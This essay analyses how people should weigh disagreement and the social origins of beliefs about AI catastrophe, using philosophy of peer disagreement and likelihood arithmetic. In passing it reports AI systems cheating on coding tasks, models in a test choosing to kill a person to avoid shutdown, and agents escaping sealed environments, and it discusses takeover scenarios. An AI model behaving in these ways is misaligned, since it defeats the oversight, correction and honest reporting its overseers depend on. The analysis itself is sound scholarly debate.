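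Some of the 2023 cruxes have also come closer to an answer. One asked whether AI would solve new mathematical problems by 2030. The sceptics gave this a 20% chance and the concerned group 10%. If OpenAI's recent claims hold up, AI has done something like this, but it should hardly have changed either group's views, according to their own forecasts. The best crux was partly about events like the Hugging Face agents' escape, but it requires evaluators to conclude that AI can also copy itself, gather resources and evade shutdown outside the laboratory. That question stays open until the end of 2030.

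Even a perfect score on forecasts for 2030 would be weak evidence that a person's forecasts for 2100 are accurate. Most research on forecasting skill concerns political events up to two years ahead. Philip Tetlock, a co-author of the 2023 study, and his colleagues have found that experts' 25-year forecasts still beat simple base rates on some questions, but are far less accurate than their two-year forecasts.

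### Should they have met halfway?

Philosophers disagree about how people should respond when someone equally informed and capable (an "epistemic peer") disagrees with them. In an example David Christensen made famous, two friends who are equally good at arithmetic each work out their share of a restaurant bill in their heads, and one gets $43 and the other $45. Christensen thinks both should become much less confident, since each is equally likely to be wrong. On this conciliatory view, a peer's disagreement is itself evidence that you have made a mistake. Thomas Kelly objects that the original evidence still counts. If one friend added up correctly and the other didn't, the first has less reason to become less confident.

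*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* describes a theorem by the economist Robert Aumann that seems to support conciliation. If two perfectly rational people start with the same prior probabilities, and each knows the other's current estimate, knows that the other knows it, and so on, their estimates must be identical. The participants in 2023 knew each other's estimates well, but they didn't share the same priors if one group started from the slowness of historical change and the other from the fate of large mammals. If permissivists are right, both starting points might be reasonable.

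It also isn't obvious where halfway would be. The average of 20% and 0.12% is about 10%, but the geometric mean of their odds corresponds to a probability of 1.7%. Either result would justify the year of extra testing that broke even at 1.25%, while the sceptics' 0.12% would not.

More seriously, neither side has to accept the other as a peer. Adam Elga, who otherwise favours giving a peer's opinion equal weight, discusses two people who disagree about abortion and so many connected questions that each thinks the other has poor judgement on the whole subject. The AI dispute is similar. The concerned group thinks it is an elementary mistake to use past rates of change to predict an unprecedented technology, while the sceptics think the same about trusting an argument that depends on ten plausible steps.

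Christensen replies that people should judge an opponent's competence on grounds independent of the disputed reasoning, because otherwise they could dismiss anyone merely for disagreeing. That is good advice, but it doesn't help the participants much. The sceptics had better forecasting records on the whole, though several of the concerned group had strong ones too, and the concerned group had studied AI for longer. The tournament's scores give no reason to prefer either group's estimate, or to think that anyone is good at estimating the risk of extinction by 2100, and averaging two unreliable estimates wouldn't help.

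The sceptical position requires more confidence than the concerned one. A sceptic who puts the risk at 0.12% can allow at most a 0.6% chance that the concerned group's estimate of 20% is correct, even if she thinks there is otherwise no risk, because 0.6% of 20% is already 0.12%. Someone who puts the risk at 20% can allow a much higher chance that the other side is right. He might think that the risk is 40% if his own reasoning is sound, and that there is an even chance that the sceptics are right. A 0.6% chance is very low for sceptics who kept stressing how uncertain long-range forecasts are.

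A sceptic could answer that she gives a sect predicting the end of the world next year even less chance of being right, and nobody thinks her arrogant for that. So it matters whether the concerned group's reasons are better than a sect's. One commenter on the institute's summary thought the study's outcome counted heavily against the group's case. He wrote that long, complicated arguments about the future are usually wrong, and that this one had failed to persuade smart people with good track records who had little to lose by changing their minds. He would have felt differently if the superforecasters had raised their estimates to 1% or 2%.

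Some of the sceptics didn't think the gap mattered much for policy. One wrote that a 1% chance of AI killing 60% of humanity should get the same response as a 25% chance, because both were "too damn high". The sceptics' median estimate of that chance was 1%.

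## Does the social origin of a belief count against it?

When two sides still disagree almost as much after weeks of argument, each is tempted to explain the other's view by where it came from. A sceptic tells a safety researcher that she fears AI only because her friends do, and she replies that he is calm only because his salary depends on it. The genetic fallacy is rejecting a claim because of how people came to believe it. The chemist August Kekulé said he worked out benzene's ring shape after dreaming of a snake biting its own tail. He was right about the shape, even though a dream is a very poor reason to believe it.

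Kumar, Themelis and colleagues, a group of professors and students at Boston University, tried to avoid this fallacy in an essay on popular arguments against AI. They think many writers and academics accept weak arguments because AI threatens their income and status. But they acknowledge that this doesn't refute the arguments, and they go on to examine each one. They respond to the claim that using chatbots does great environmental harm by saying that a year of heavy use causes about 11 kilograms of carbon dioxide emissions, while the average American causes about 14 tonnes. If those figures are right, they count against the claim whether or not AI threatens its critics' income or status.

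The social origin of a belief can't show that it is false, but it can make the fact that someone holds it weak evidence that it is true. A thermometer stuck at 20 degrees may happen to be right, but nobody learns anything about the weather by reading it. This matters for beliefs about superintelligence because few people can check the arguments for themselves, so they rely partly on what others believe.

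### The debunking argument

A debunking argument says that we should doubt a belief because its cause has no suitable connection with the truth. Suppose that Mira, the student who joined an AI safety reading group, now expects an AI catastrophe. The argument against her belief has three premises:

1. Mira expects a catastrophe because she joined the group.
2. Joining the group would have led her to expect a catastrophe whether or not one was coming.
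3. Anyone who learns that her belief has a cause like this should become less confident in it, unless she has other grounds for it.

If all three are true and Mira has no other grounds, she should become less confident. A catastrophe may still be coming.

When a belief is socially selected, the claim that the group caused it is often wrong. If Mira joined because she was already worried, she would probably have believed the same thing without the group. The argument then fails against her and every other member who was worried on arrival. So selection can make a group's agreement poor evidence for an outsider without giving those members a reason to doubt themselves.

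It is also harder than it looks to show that joining the group would have alarmed Mira whether or not AI was dangerous. The group may have shown her experiments in which models hid their goals. If those experiments would probably have turned out differently had the danger been imaginary, her belief depends on the truth, even though she found the evidence by chance. People owe many well-founded beliefs to luck, such as having a good physics teacher. The debunking argument works only if the group would have persuaded her whatever the evidence was.

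### Oxford, Harvard and the reading group

Philosophers disagree most about whether learning the cause of a belief should make someone less confident in it. Their standard example comes from the philosopher G. A. Cohen, who in 1961 chose Oxford over Harvard for graduate work, mainly because Europe sounded more exciting than Massachusetts. He later noticed that Oxford graduates of his generation tended to accept the analytic/synthetic distinction, while Harvard graduates tended to reject it. The distinction is between statements true by meaning alone, such as "all bachelors are unmarried", and statements whose truth depends on what the world is like. Both groups knew the same arguments. Cohen found this disturbing, because having studied at Oxford was "no reason to think that the distinction is sound".

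White (2010), in *You just believe that because*, doubts that the origin of a belief is a separate reason for concern. Some causes of a belief are also reasons for it. For example, White believes that Tom's new baby is a boy because he remembers that its name is Owen, and that memory also supports the belief. Cohen's choice of university doesn't support his belief, but White thinks it is unsettling for Cohen only because it points to the more familiar problem that equally able people disagree with him. White also considers a version in which Harvard has no graduate students, but any it did have would reject the distinction. He thinks Cohen should still be uneasy, because clever philosophers can make a strong case for a false view, so the problem is again disagreement. If White is right, Mira learns nothing new from a friend who says, "You only believe that because of your reading group."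 She already knew that the evidence was thin and that many capable people were not alarmed.

In *Irrelevant Influences*, Vavova (2016) replies that disagreement can't be the whole explanation, because everyone might share the same bias. If a dictator had brainwashed an entire country, nobody there would disagree, but a citizen who found out should still doubt what he had been taught. She proposes that people should revise a belief to the extent that they have good independent reason to think they are mistaken. To judge this independently, they must set aside the belief itself and the arguments that led them to it.

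In her main example, people watch a video, read some data on pet therapy for elderly patients, and become convinced that it works. The experimenters then tell them that half of them saw a video with subliminal cues, and that everyone who did came to believe what the cues suggested. A participant can't reasonably infer from her belief that pet therapy works that she saw the ordinary video.

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that she had no idea beforehand whether pet therapy works, and that people who read such data without cues reach the right answer 90% of the time. At first she should be 90% confident. After she hears about the cues, she has to allow for an even chance that she would have been convinced regardless of the data. She then had a 95% chance of being convinced if the therapy works and a 55% chance if it doesn't, so her confidence should fall to 63%. It should stay above 50% because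 she may have read the data properly.

On Vavova's principle, Cohen probably should have worried, because he thought Harvard was just as good as Oxford at training philosophers. He would have had less reason to worry if he had known that Harvard students were more easily swayed by their teachers, for example because W. V. Quine at Harvard was much more charismatic than A. J. Ayer at Oxford.

Mira can ask the same question. Suppose equally able students who joined the robotics club are not alarmed. If she would expect both clubs to be equally good at judging AI, leaving aside their views on catastrophe, she is in Cohen's position and should become less confident. If her group reads its best critics and the robotics club never discusses the subject, she has an independent reason to trust her group more. She can't argue that her group is more trustworthy because it is right about catastrophe.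 The robotics students should examine their own calm in the same way.

White suspects that any demand for independent grounds leads to general scepticism, because nobody can check her own reliability without relying on some of her beliefs. Vavova avoids this by asking people to revise a belief only when they have a positive reason to suspect a mistake. Nobody has a record of correctly predicting what superintelligent systems do, so requiring independent proof of reliability would count against every view about AI catastrophe, including the view that it won't happen.

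Schoenfield is more lenient towards people whose evidence permits more than one view. She distinguishes having independent reason to think that your reasoning may be irrational from having independent reason to think that it may have led you to a falsehood. She rejects the principle that the second should make you less confident, because it conflicts with permissivism. So if the evidence on AI permits both alarm and calm, Mira could learn that she would have been calm in another club and still keep her belief, because she would have been rational in either case. Schoenfield makes an exception for Cohen, who may have reasoned against his own standards. Vavova thinks that bias, poor memory or wishful thinking could lead anyone to break their own standards, so permissivism reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

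Schoenfield's defence does little to help someone decide whether to trust Mira. If two students can rationally end up alarmed or calm depending on which club they joined, an observer can't learn much about AI from either student's opinion.

### What someone's belief is worth as evidence

To decide how much weight to give a person's belief, an observer can ask how much likelier that person is to hold it if it is true than if it is false. The answer is a likelihood ratio. For a person who is alarmed about AI, the observer updates her own odds of catastrophe as follows:

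new odds = old odds × P(alarmed, if catastrophe is coming) / P(alarmed, if it isn't).

Suppose the observer starts with a credence of 10%, or odds of 1 to 9. The table gives invented probabilities for six people she might hear from.

| Who she hears from | Chance of this view if catastrophe is coming | Chance of this view if it isn't | Likelihood ratio | Her new credence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alarmed member of a safety organisation | 0.9 | 0.8 | 1.125 | 11% |
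| Alarmed outsider | 0.5 | 0.1 | 5 | 36% |
| Reassuring employee of an AI company | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.89 | 9% |
| Reassuring outsider | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 2% |
| Unalarmed member of a safety organisation | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 5% |
| Alarmed employee of an AI company | 0.2 | 0.1 | 2 | 18% |

The safety organisation member's alarm hardly changes the observer's mind, because he would probably have been alarmed whether or not catastrophe was coming. The outsider's alarm is much stronger evidence, because he has a 50% chance of being alarmed if catastrophe is coming and only a 10% chance if it isn't. The company employee's reassurance is weak evidence because he would probably have been reassuring either way.

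If someone would be alarmed whatever the truth, her alarm isn't evidence either way. The likelihood ratio is exactly 1, and the observer's credence should stay at 10%. People often go from "she would say that anyway" to "so it probably isn't true", but only the first claim is justified.

The last two rows of the table suggest that people who disagree with their own group are more informative than those who agree with it. But how much an observer learns from them depends on how the observer heard of them. On these numbers, a company with 1,000 employees would have about 100 alarmed ones if no catastrophe was coming and about 200 if one was. A journalist looking for an alarmed employee would find one either way, so the observer learns almost nothing from a single interview and would learn far more from a staff survey. The same applies when a sceptic publicises the fact that a former safety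 researcher has lost faith in the cause.

The evidence that exists now also limits how much anyone's opinion about a future catastrophe should move an observer, because people can respond to the truth about it only through that evidence. Suppose the strongest evidence anyone has seen is three times as likely if catastrophe is coming as if it isn't. Then nobody's alarm can have a likelihood ratio above 3, however careful and disinterested the person is, and hearing of it should never take the observer from 10% to more than 25%. The ratio of 5 for the outsider therefore assumes that someone could have seen fairly strong evidence. When a question is unsettled because the evidence is weak, even an ideal judge's opinion, given without reasons, should move the observer only a little.

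Nobody can look up these probabilities, so an observer has to guess what a person would believe if the evidence had been different. She may be tempted to choose 0.9 and 0.8 for opponents and 0.5 and 0.1 for friends. If she gives an alarmed researcher a ratio close to 1 because of where he works, she needs a reason to treat a reassuring engineer differently.

The test also measures only how much weight a person's belief deserves from someone who hasn't examined the reasons for it. If the safety researcher explains his argument and the observer can follow every step, she should judge the argument and mostly ignore who made it, as she would with a mathematical proof whose author wanted the prize money.

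### When both sides have something to gain

Safety organisations depend on donors who fear a catastrophe, and AI companies depend on investors who expect to profit from the technology. Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, who called the leading story of AI doom unfalsifiable, founded a company that aims to automate work. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote that story, work for a nonprofit that needs support from people worried about AI. Anyone who dismisses one side because of its interests has to dismiss the other too. This applies David Bloor's symmetry principle to financial interests. Neither side's interests help to decide whether the story is unfalsifiable.

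In the table above, the statements of the alarmed member of a safety organisation and the reassuring company employee cancel out exactly. An observer who hears both multiplies her odds by 0.9/0.8 and then by 0.8/0.9, which returns her to 10%. She would also have returned to her starting credence if it had been 1% or 60%. The result is therefore no evidence that the truth lies halfway between the two views, and she shouldn't count it in favour of the reassuring one on the grounds that the burden of proof lies with those who raise the alarm.

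One objection is that the interests are not equally strong. Some employees of AI companies own stock worth millions, while a safety researcher may have taken a pay cut. This difference would matter if larger financial stakes reliably had more effect on people's beliefs. But people also want to keep their friends and feel important, and those motives could be just as strong in a nonprofit. An observer can't tell from pay alone how much each interest affects belief.

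Some explanations that appeal to self-interest would fit whatever a person said. If an executive says AI is safe, critics say he is protecting his share price, and if he says it could kill everyone, they say he is advertising how powerful it is. Either explanation could be correct in a given case. But if his interest gives him equal reason to make either statement, it doesn't help explain why he chose one over the other.

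People with a stake in a question also tend to know more about it. Kumar and colleagues mention the psychologist Paul Bloom's remark that asking academics about ChatGPT is like asking taxi drivers about Uber. Taxi drivers have a lot to lose from Uber, but they also know a lot about driving passengers around a city. Kumar and colleagues accept that the academics' position could distort or sharpen their view of AI, and say that the way to find out is to examine their arguments. The people who have run the most tests for deceptive behaviour in AI models often have careers that depend on its being a serious problem, and many of those who know most about training the models work for companies that sell them. An observer who ignored everyone with a stake would be left mostly with people who had never looked closely at the subject.

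Academics' interests don't consistently favour either side of the debate about catastrophe. A professor whose status depends on his writing has a motive to believe that language models are shallow and unreliable. That belief may also lead him to dismiss an AI takeover as absurd, for a motive unrelated to AI companies' profits. Kumar and colleagues, who criticise several arguments that such academics make, list human extinction among the concerns about AI that deserve to be taken more seriously.

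### The comparison with apocalyptic religion

Another way to explain alarm by its origin is to compare it with religious prophecy, as Dario Amodei did when he warned against a "quasi-religious" way of thinking about AI risk. Thelot (2026), in *The AI Apocalypse*, develops the comparison in detail. He finds the same six stages in Jewish and Christian accounts of the end of the world and in stories about AI:

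| Stage | Version in stories about AI |
|---|---|
| A corrupt present | Human bodies and minds are flawed |
| A prophecy | Superintelligence will free people from their bodies |
| A time of trials | People lose their jobs and society falls into turmoil |
| A threat to survival | A misaligned superintelligence could end humanity |
| A rescue | Researchers solve the alignment problem |
| A perfect new world | Superintelligence brings abundance and endless life |

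Thelot concludes from these similarities that the warnings matter less for policy and are more interesting as an expression of "repressed ancient anxieties".

The six stages combine the beliefs of different people. The prophecy and the perfect world come mostly from enthusiasts, and the threat to survival mostly from people alarmed by AI. Thelot cites Robert Geraci's 2008 article on "apocalyptic AI", which drew on books by Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil, who looked forward to the transformation they predicted. Thelot says that in both kinds of story the cataclysm must happen before paradise can arrive. That doesn't fit Yudkowsky and Soares, who expect superintelligence to kill everyone and oppose building it.

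If the resemblance is a reason for suspicion, it should also make people suspicious of AI companies' promises. Sam Altman comes at least as close to promising paradise as anything in the warnings does when he writes, in a passage Kumar and colleagues quote, that in a decade "perhaps everyone on Earth" will be able to accomplish more than the most impactful person can today.

The pattern Thelot describes is poor evidence that a danger is imaginary. His own secular example of the rescue stage is scientists working out at the last moment how to divert an asteroid. Asteroids do hit the Earth, and in 2022 NASA deliberately crashed a spacecraft into one and changed its orbit. A real danger that people might avert will also produce a story with a warning, a threat and a possible rescue. Suppose there is a 90% chance that people would tell such a story about AI if the danger were imaginary, and an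 80% chance if it were real. The resemblance should then lower a 10% credence that the danger is real to only about 9%.

The comparison with religion is more useful for explaining how people respond to the idea of catastrophe. A familiar story is easier to remember and pass on. A prophecy also usually includes a call to act, which may help explain why some people reorganise their careers and donations around AI. In 2010 a member of LessWrong suggested that a future superintelligence might torment people who had known it was possible but had not helped to create it. Yudkowsky banned discussion of the idea and said it had psychologically harmed some readers. Other members compared it to Pascal's wager, or to the God who punished sinners in their Sunday school lessons. The religious pattern may well explain much of the fear in this case, because there was no evidence that any such system would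 exist.

In some cases, the comparison lowers the value of a person's belief as evidence. Someone who was drawn to the idea of AI catastrophe because it replaced a religious belief she had lost might have accepted it whether or not it was true, so her alarm would have a likelihood ratio close to 1. But an observer would have to show this about her in particular, because the resemblance between the two stories doesn't show why any one person believes either of them.

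Failed prophecies may be weaker evidence against a warning about AI than they seem. Thelot mentions a Wikipedia list of more than 200 predictions that the world was about to end. If we treat a warning about AI as the next item on that list, a common rule for estimating the chance of something that has never happened in 200 trials gives 1 in 202, or about 0.5%. But nobody would be left to record a correct prediction of human extinction, so a list like this could contain only failures. That problem doesn't apply to most of the religious predictions, which expected at least some people to survive, and their failure is good evidence that scripture is a poor guide to dates.

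A more serious problem is that the result depends on which list the warning belongs to. Geoffrey Hinton's warning could also go on a much shorter list of warnings that scientists have given about their own inventions, some of which were right. Choosing between the lists requires looking at what the warning is based on. Most of the predictions on Wikipedia's list rely on religious authority. The case for AI catastrophe relies on claims that training can give a system goals its developers didn't intend, that such a system would resist correction, and that it could succeed. Researchers can already test parts of these claims on existing models, and the results don't depend on any resemblance to the Book of Revelation.

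## How can motivated or socially selected belief be told from reasonable judgement?

A belief with a suspicious origin may still be well supported, so examining the case for it is better than guessing at motives. Six tests help with this. They can't prove a claim true or false, but they help show how much confidence the case for it justifies. People can apply them to their own views as well as their opponents'.

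### Naming in advance what would change one's mind

Someone who puts the probability of AI catastrophe at 60% should be able to say what would change that figure, by when and by how much. She might say, for example, that she will lower it to 40% if outside testers find no hidden goals in the next two generations of models. It is a bad sign if only the catastrophe itself would change her estimate, or if she waits to see each result before deciding what it means.

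In November 2025 Barnett and colleagues argued that Yudkowsky and Soares's book fails this test. They wanted predictions about systems that come before superintelligence, and called a theory that makes none "functionally unfalsifiable". They agreed that it would be unreasonable to demand an existing unfriendly superintelligence as proof. They also complained that Yudkowsky and Soares had not foreseen language models or how easily developers would make them friendly, yet always found that new evidence fitted their view.

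The online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book lists six kinds of misbehaviour by real systems. For example, Claude 3.7 Sonnet cheated on coding tasks, and xAI's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler". Yudkowsky and Soares say this is what one would expect if AI has "alien drives". Barnett and colleagues reply that the behaviour is all too human, since Hitler was a person. S.K. disagrees in *Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom*, a line-by-line response, arguing that Grok apparently became MechaHitler because of a badly worded instruction not to avoid politically incorrect claims, and that hardly any human would react like that. If both sides can claim the same incidents, "alien" is too vague a word to test. Whether the drives are alien may not matter much either, because S.K. and another commenter point out that a very powerful system with human drives could also be dangerous.

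The two sides also disagree about how much can be learned from an AI's good behaviour. Yudkowsky and Soares give little weight to a chatbot's friendliness, because its developers trained it until it seemed friendly. Barnett and colleagues compare this to suspecting that a coworker who brings in home-made cookies plans to poison the office. But nobody trained the coworker by rewarding every display of generosity, and we know far more about what other people want than about what a language model wants. S.K. adds that no present system could survive without people, so it would gain nothing by attacking them. If that is right, we can learn little from the absence of murderous plots so far.

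Several people who replied to Barnett and colleagues thought they were wrong to insist on experiments, because a logical argument can also be a reason for concern. But the essay itself includes a logical argument, about evolution. Natural selection can change only the genome, which contains very little of what a brain learns, whereas training adjusts every number in an AI model's network. Barnett and colleagues conclude that developers mostly get what they train for, much as children raised to think it immoral to lend money at interest will reliably think so as adults. One commenter answered that developers don't choose those numbers individually, but choose a measure of success and a rule for adjusting the network, both simple enough to fit in DNA, and find out by trial what works. This is a good reply, because being able to adjust every number is little help to developers who don't know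 what to set the numbers to. But the reply doesn't show how far a system's goals will end up from the intended ones.

A prediction can also be reliable even if nobody can predict the steps along the way. In the discussion under *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy*, one commenter cited a favourite MIRI example: people can't predict the moves of the chess program Stockfish, but they can predict that it will beat them. Another accepted that chemists can often predict how a reaction will end without knowing its stages, but pointed out that they have strong evidence and theory to go on. Predictions about Stockfish also rest on strong evidence, since it has won an enormous number of games, but there is no such record for a superintelligence.

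Barnett and colleagues are right that the book's arguments don't justify its confidence, but calling them "unfalsifiable" is an overstatement. Developers could write down how a new model should behave in situations unlike its training, and outsiders could then test it in those situations. Barnett and colleagues should expect its behaviour to match the description closely, and more closely with each generation, while Yudkowsky and Soares should expect failures that come back in new forms. For this test to work, Yudkowsky would have to say how to recognise a real improvement. He has suggested that companies may use patches that "push the weirdness further from view" to stop chatbots feeding users' delusions. If every apparent fix might only hide the problem, no result could reassure him. Barnett and colleagues also need to say what would make them more worried, which they don't do in their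 essay.

### Judging evidence by the same standard whichever side it helps

The best time to judge a study's method is before seeing the result. Someone who has already seen it can imagine the opposite result and check whether they would judge the method the same way. In one experiment, Anthropic tested models in an invented scenario, and several chose to kill a person to avoid being shut down. A sceptic may dismiss this because the scenario was artificial, but if she would have cited the experiment had every model let itself be shut down, her real objection is to the result.

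*AI Risk Skepticism* fails this test. It discounts AI researchers who doubt the danger as "wrong experts" because most of them don't specialise in safety. Yet it presents open letters signed by thousands of leading practitioners as evidence of a consensus that the risk matters. There weren't thousands of safety specialists in 2021, so most of those signatories must also have lacked the specialism it expects of doubters.

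Someone can apply the same standard to every observation and still give some more weight than others. Suppose developers train a chatbot to be polite, and it is polite in 99% of conversations if its goals are good and in 95% if they are bad. A polite conversation is then almost no evidence either way, but a hostile one is five times as likely if the goals are bad. So Yudkowsky and Soares can reasonably give more weight to bad behaviour than to good.

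An AI system's good behaviour is still some evidence that its goals are good. If the conversations were independent, a hundred polite ones in a row would favour good goals by about 62 to 1, so Barnett and colleagues have a point when they mention the millions of people who use AI every day. But the conversations are not independent if the system is polite only because it lacks the power to do anything else. It would then be polite every time for the same reason, and the conversations after the first would add no evidence.

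### Counting independent sources, not voices

This test involves tracing each person's opinion back to the experiment, argument or donor behind it, and counting those sources rather than the people. A newcomer who hears one argument from ten colleagues and counts it ten times can become almost certain of catastrophe without good reason. A conclusion is more likely to reflect reasonable judgement if researchers with different methods and interests reached it.

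The claim that training can reward the wrong behaviour has independent support. One commenter on Barnett and colleagues' essay described a 1998 experiment in which researchers rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards a target but didn't penalise it for riding away, so it rode in circles. In a 2004 experiment, a Lego robot rewarded for staying on a track learned to go forwards along a straight stretch and then reverse back over it. The commenter argued, fairly, that Yudkowsky deserves no special credit for predicting such failures. But the experiments also mean that people with no stake in the extinction debate have confirmed one step of his argument.

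Newer findings are often less secure. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* includes a pilot study of ten alignment papers, none of which cited an independent replication, outside audit or external attempt to break its central claim. This suggests that such checks are uncommon, although one person coded all ten papers, and the sample is so small that the true share of papers citing a check could be as high as 28%.

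Checking whether those who agree drew on the same source can mislead if people treat every shared source as a weakness. Physicists learn from the same few textbooks, but they have also checked much of what is in them. People may also be tempted to trace only their opponents' sources, and with enough effort they can find a common origin for almost any agreement.

### Near-term forecasting record

A useful record of someone's judgement contains all their dated predictions and compares them with rivals' predictions or a simple trend. People seldom keep one. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* describes Yudkowsky's career as guided at each stage by a dramatic and seemingly overconfident belief about technology. The post set out to publicise the negative side of his record because newcomers to the community tended to know only the positive side. It is a useful corrective, but his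 accuracy can't be judged from only his misses or only his hits.

In *Why Are We Talking About Superintelligence?*, Newport describes himself as a critic who argues that AI progress is stalling well short of superintelligence. He also says that people with engineering experience can make reasonable predictions about the near future. By that standard, the capability results of 2026 count against him, though progress could still stall later.

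People who forecast one question accurately may not be reliable on another. In the 2022 tournament, forecasters' accuracy on short-range questions had almost no correlation with how likely they thought extinction was. Someone who correctly predicted the speed of AI progress deserves a hearing on that subject, but may have no special insight into whether a superintelligent system would turn against people.

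Bets are supposed to make forecasters honest, but it is hard to bet on catastrophe because anyone who bets on it can't collect if they win. Two commenters on the essay tried to get around this with a bet in which the sceptic would pay $1,000 immediately and the other would pay back $2,000, adjusted for stock-market growth, at the end of 2034. The borrower would expect to profit only if she thought there was more than a 50% chance that repaying wouldn't matter by then, because everyone was dead or extremely rich. But the sceptic guessed there was a 25% chance that she wouldn't pay, which was far higher than his credence in extinction. The terms of such a bet would reflect how far he trusted her more than what either of them thought of AI.

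### Conduct against one's own interest

If a person gives something up because of a belief, we can ask whether someone without the belief would have done the same. Much of the argument about Barnett and colleagues' essay was about money. One reader found it hard to trust the founders of Mechanize, a company whose long-term goal is to automate all valuable work. Another replied that MIRI, which by his account pays Yudkowsky $600,000 a year, would soon lose its donors if it announced that the risk was low. MIRI was trying to raise $6 million at the time (MIRI, 2025).

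Yudkowsky answered that a donor once gave him cryptocurrency, separately from MIRI, partly so that he would feel free to change his mind. He also said he had changed MIRI's mission twice. MIRI aimed to build advanced AI as fast as possible until 2001, when he told its main backer that alignment might be a problem. In the early 2020s he declared that technical research would not solve that problem in time, and MIRI turned to warning the public. Both changes were hard to make, and the second meant admitting that two decades of work had not been enough. But he became more alarmed each time, so the changes don't show that he would find it easy to become less alarmed.

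One of the Mechanize founders replied that he had criticised the case for AI risk publicly since at least 2023, before he had any plan to start a company. He thought people's views depend much more on their social circle than on money. If his account is right, his beliefs led him to the company, rather than the company shaping his beliefs. Another commenter noted that this defence mainly answers a charge of lying, whereas motivated reasoning is self-deception.

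The test misleads when people treat it as evidence of more than sincerity, or when they overlook rewards such as fame or friends' admiration.

### Confidence no greater than the weakest step allows

An argument with several steps can't be more certain than its least certain step, and is usually much less so. *AI Risk Skepticism* quotes Michael Shermer, founder of the Skeptics Society, who objects that doomsday scenarios need "a long sequence of if-then contingencies" and collapse if any one of them fails. Suppose that catastrophe requires five things:

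1. Companies build superintelligence.
2. Its goals are wrong.
3. It resists correction.
4. It is able to defeat people.
5. Nobody stops it in time.

If each has an 80% chance of being true, given that the earlier ones are, the probability of all five is

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 33%.

Someone who finds every step quite convincing should therefore still think catastrophe probably won't happen. To be 90% confident of catastrophe from this argument, she would need to be about 98% sure of each step on average, and to be 99% confident, she would need to be about 99.8% sure.

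The phrase "given that the earlier ones are" matters, because people often estimate each step separately and then multiply. That gives the wrong answer if the steps tend to be true or false together. Suppose there is a 70% chance that the alarmed view of AI is broadly right, in which case each step has a 98% chance of being true, and a 30% chance that it is broadly wrong, in which case each has a 38% chance. Taken separately, every step still has an 80% chance. But the probability that all five are true is now

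0.7 × 0.98⁵ + 0.3 × 0.38⁵ ≈ 64%.

*Resources for Part II* of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* concedes that any one story of extinction becomes very unlikely after a few choices, but argues that many paths lead to the same destination. Suppose every path requires the same two initial steps, which have a 64% chance of both being true, and an AI system then has three independent ways to cause catastrophe, each with three further steps at 80%. The chance that at least one of the three succeeds is 88%, so the overall probability is 0.64 × 0.88, or about 57%. More paths could raise this figure, but never above 64%. Listing more ways an AI could kill people therefore doesn't help if the doubtful step is whether it would have the wrong goals.

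Anyone can make a claim look unlikely by dividing it into more steps. Five steps at 80% each give 33%, but splitting each step in two and assigning 80% to every part gives 11%. The same arithmetic can also support the opposite conclusion. If survival requires that developers notice the problem, understand it, find a solution, have time to apply it and persuade their rivals to do the same, then five steps at 80% give a 33% chance of survival. So counting steps doesn't help until people have argued about which outcome depends on every step happening.

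### The tests applied to three claims

These verdicts concern the published case for each claim, and some people who accept the claim may have better reasons.

| Test | Extinction is nearly certain | The risk is negligible | Companies can manage it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming what would change one's mind | Poor: few predictions about systems before superintelligence | Mixed: some of the reasons are testable, but the conclusion survives when they weaken | Mixed: companies set conditions for stopping, but can rewrite them |
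| Same standard for all evidence | Mixed: discounts good behaviour, with some justification | Mixed: blames incidents on artificial tests, also with some justification | Poor: a pass shows that a model is safe, while a failure becomes something to patch |
| Independent sources | Good on wrong goals, poor on later steps | Good, though some of the reasons conflict | Poor: the companies supply most of the evidence |
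| Near-term record | Mixed: right that AI would become powerful, wrong about how | Poor on capabilities | Poor on containing agents |
| Conduct against interest | Some costly acts, which show sincerity | Little evidence | Some costly delays, most with other benefits |
| Weakest step | Poor | Poor for 0.01%, better for 1% | Poor |

The weakest step in the case for near certainty is the claim that developers get only one attempt. MIRI's figure of more than 90% already assumes weak policy, but it still requires great confidence in every other step, and 98% confidence is especially hard to justify for this one. Barnett and colleagues point out that Microsoft is too powerful for anyone to switch off easily, yet far too weak to take over the world. AI systems might spend years in that middle range, where people could find and correct their faults. S.K. responds with the scenario AI 2027, in which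 one generation of AI is already misaligned, but nobody notices because researchers can't read its reasoning. The scenario shows how gradual correction could fail, but a scenario can't show that it almost always would. S.K. also remarks that a 20% chance of genocide would be reason enough not to build superintelligence, so opponents of building it don't need to claim that catastrophe is nearly certain.

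Those who call the risk negligible have an easier task in one respect, because the catastrophe won't happen if any one step leading to it fails. They have varied reasons for expecting a step to fail, but these reasons are not all compatible. LeCun's main reason is that language models are a dead end, which is hard to reconcile with Kaplan's view that human-level AI may already exist.

Very small risk estimates are harder to justify. Suppose LeCun were 95% sure that language models are a dead end, and thought that otherwise the risk of catastrophe would be 10%. That alone would make the risk 0.5%, fifty times the 0.01% that others report for him. It also leaves out the chance that some other method succeeds, and he leads a company developing one. He has now made an exception for mathematics and software, but his concern is still zero. His other reason, that AI advances gradually, may justify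 this, but then his estimate would depend mostly on that reason, which would have to be almost certain.

One commenter on the essay was even more confident, and gave less than a 0.001% chance that a single person or AI system would come to dominate everyone else within ten years. He noted that Elon Musk's fortune is only about half a percent of the value of the world's listed companies. Another replied that early humans were cleverer than other animals for a long time before they suddenly became far more powerful. Musk's wealth is a poor guide here, since he can't copy himself. The first commenter admitted that his figure was a guess but still endorsed it.

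Confidence in the companies is the easiest of the three claims to test, and so far it has not held up well. Developers said their agents were in sealed environments, and the agents got out. The claim also has to hold for several companies at once. If five are building superintelligence and each independently has a 90% chance of keeping its system under control, the chance that all five do so is only 59%. The chance could be higher if they share safety methods that work, but a hidden flaw in a shared method would make them all fail together, and the 90% estimate would have been too high.

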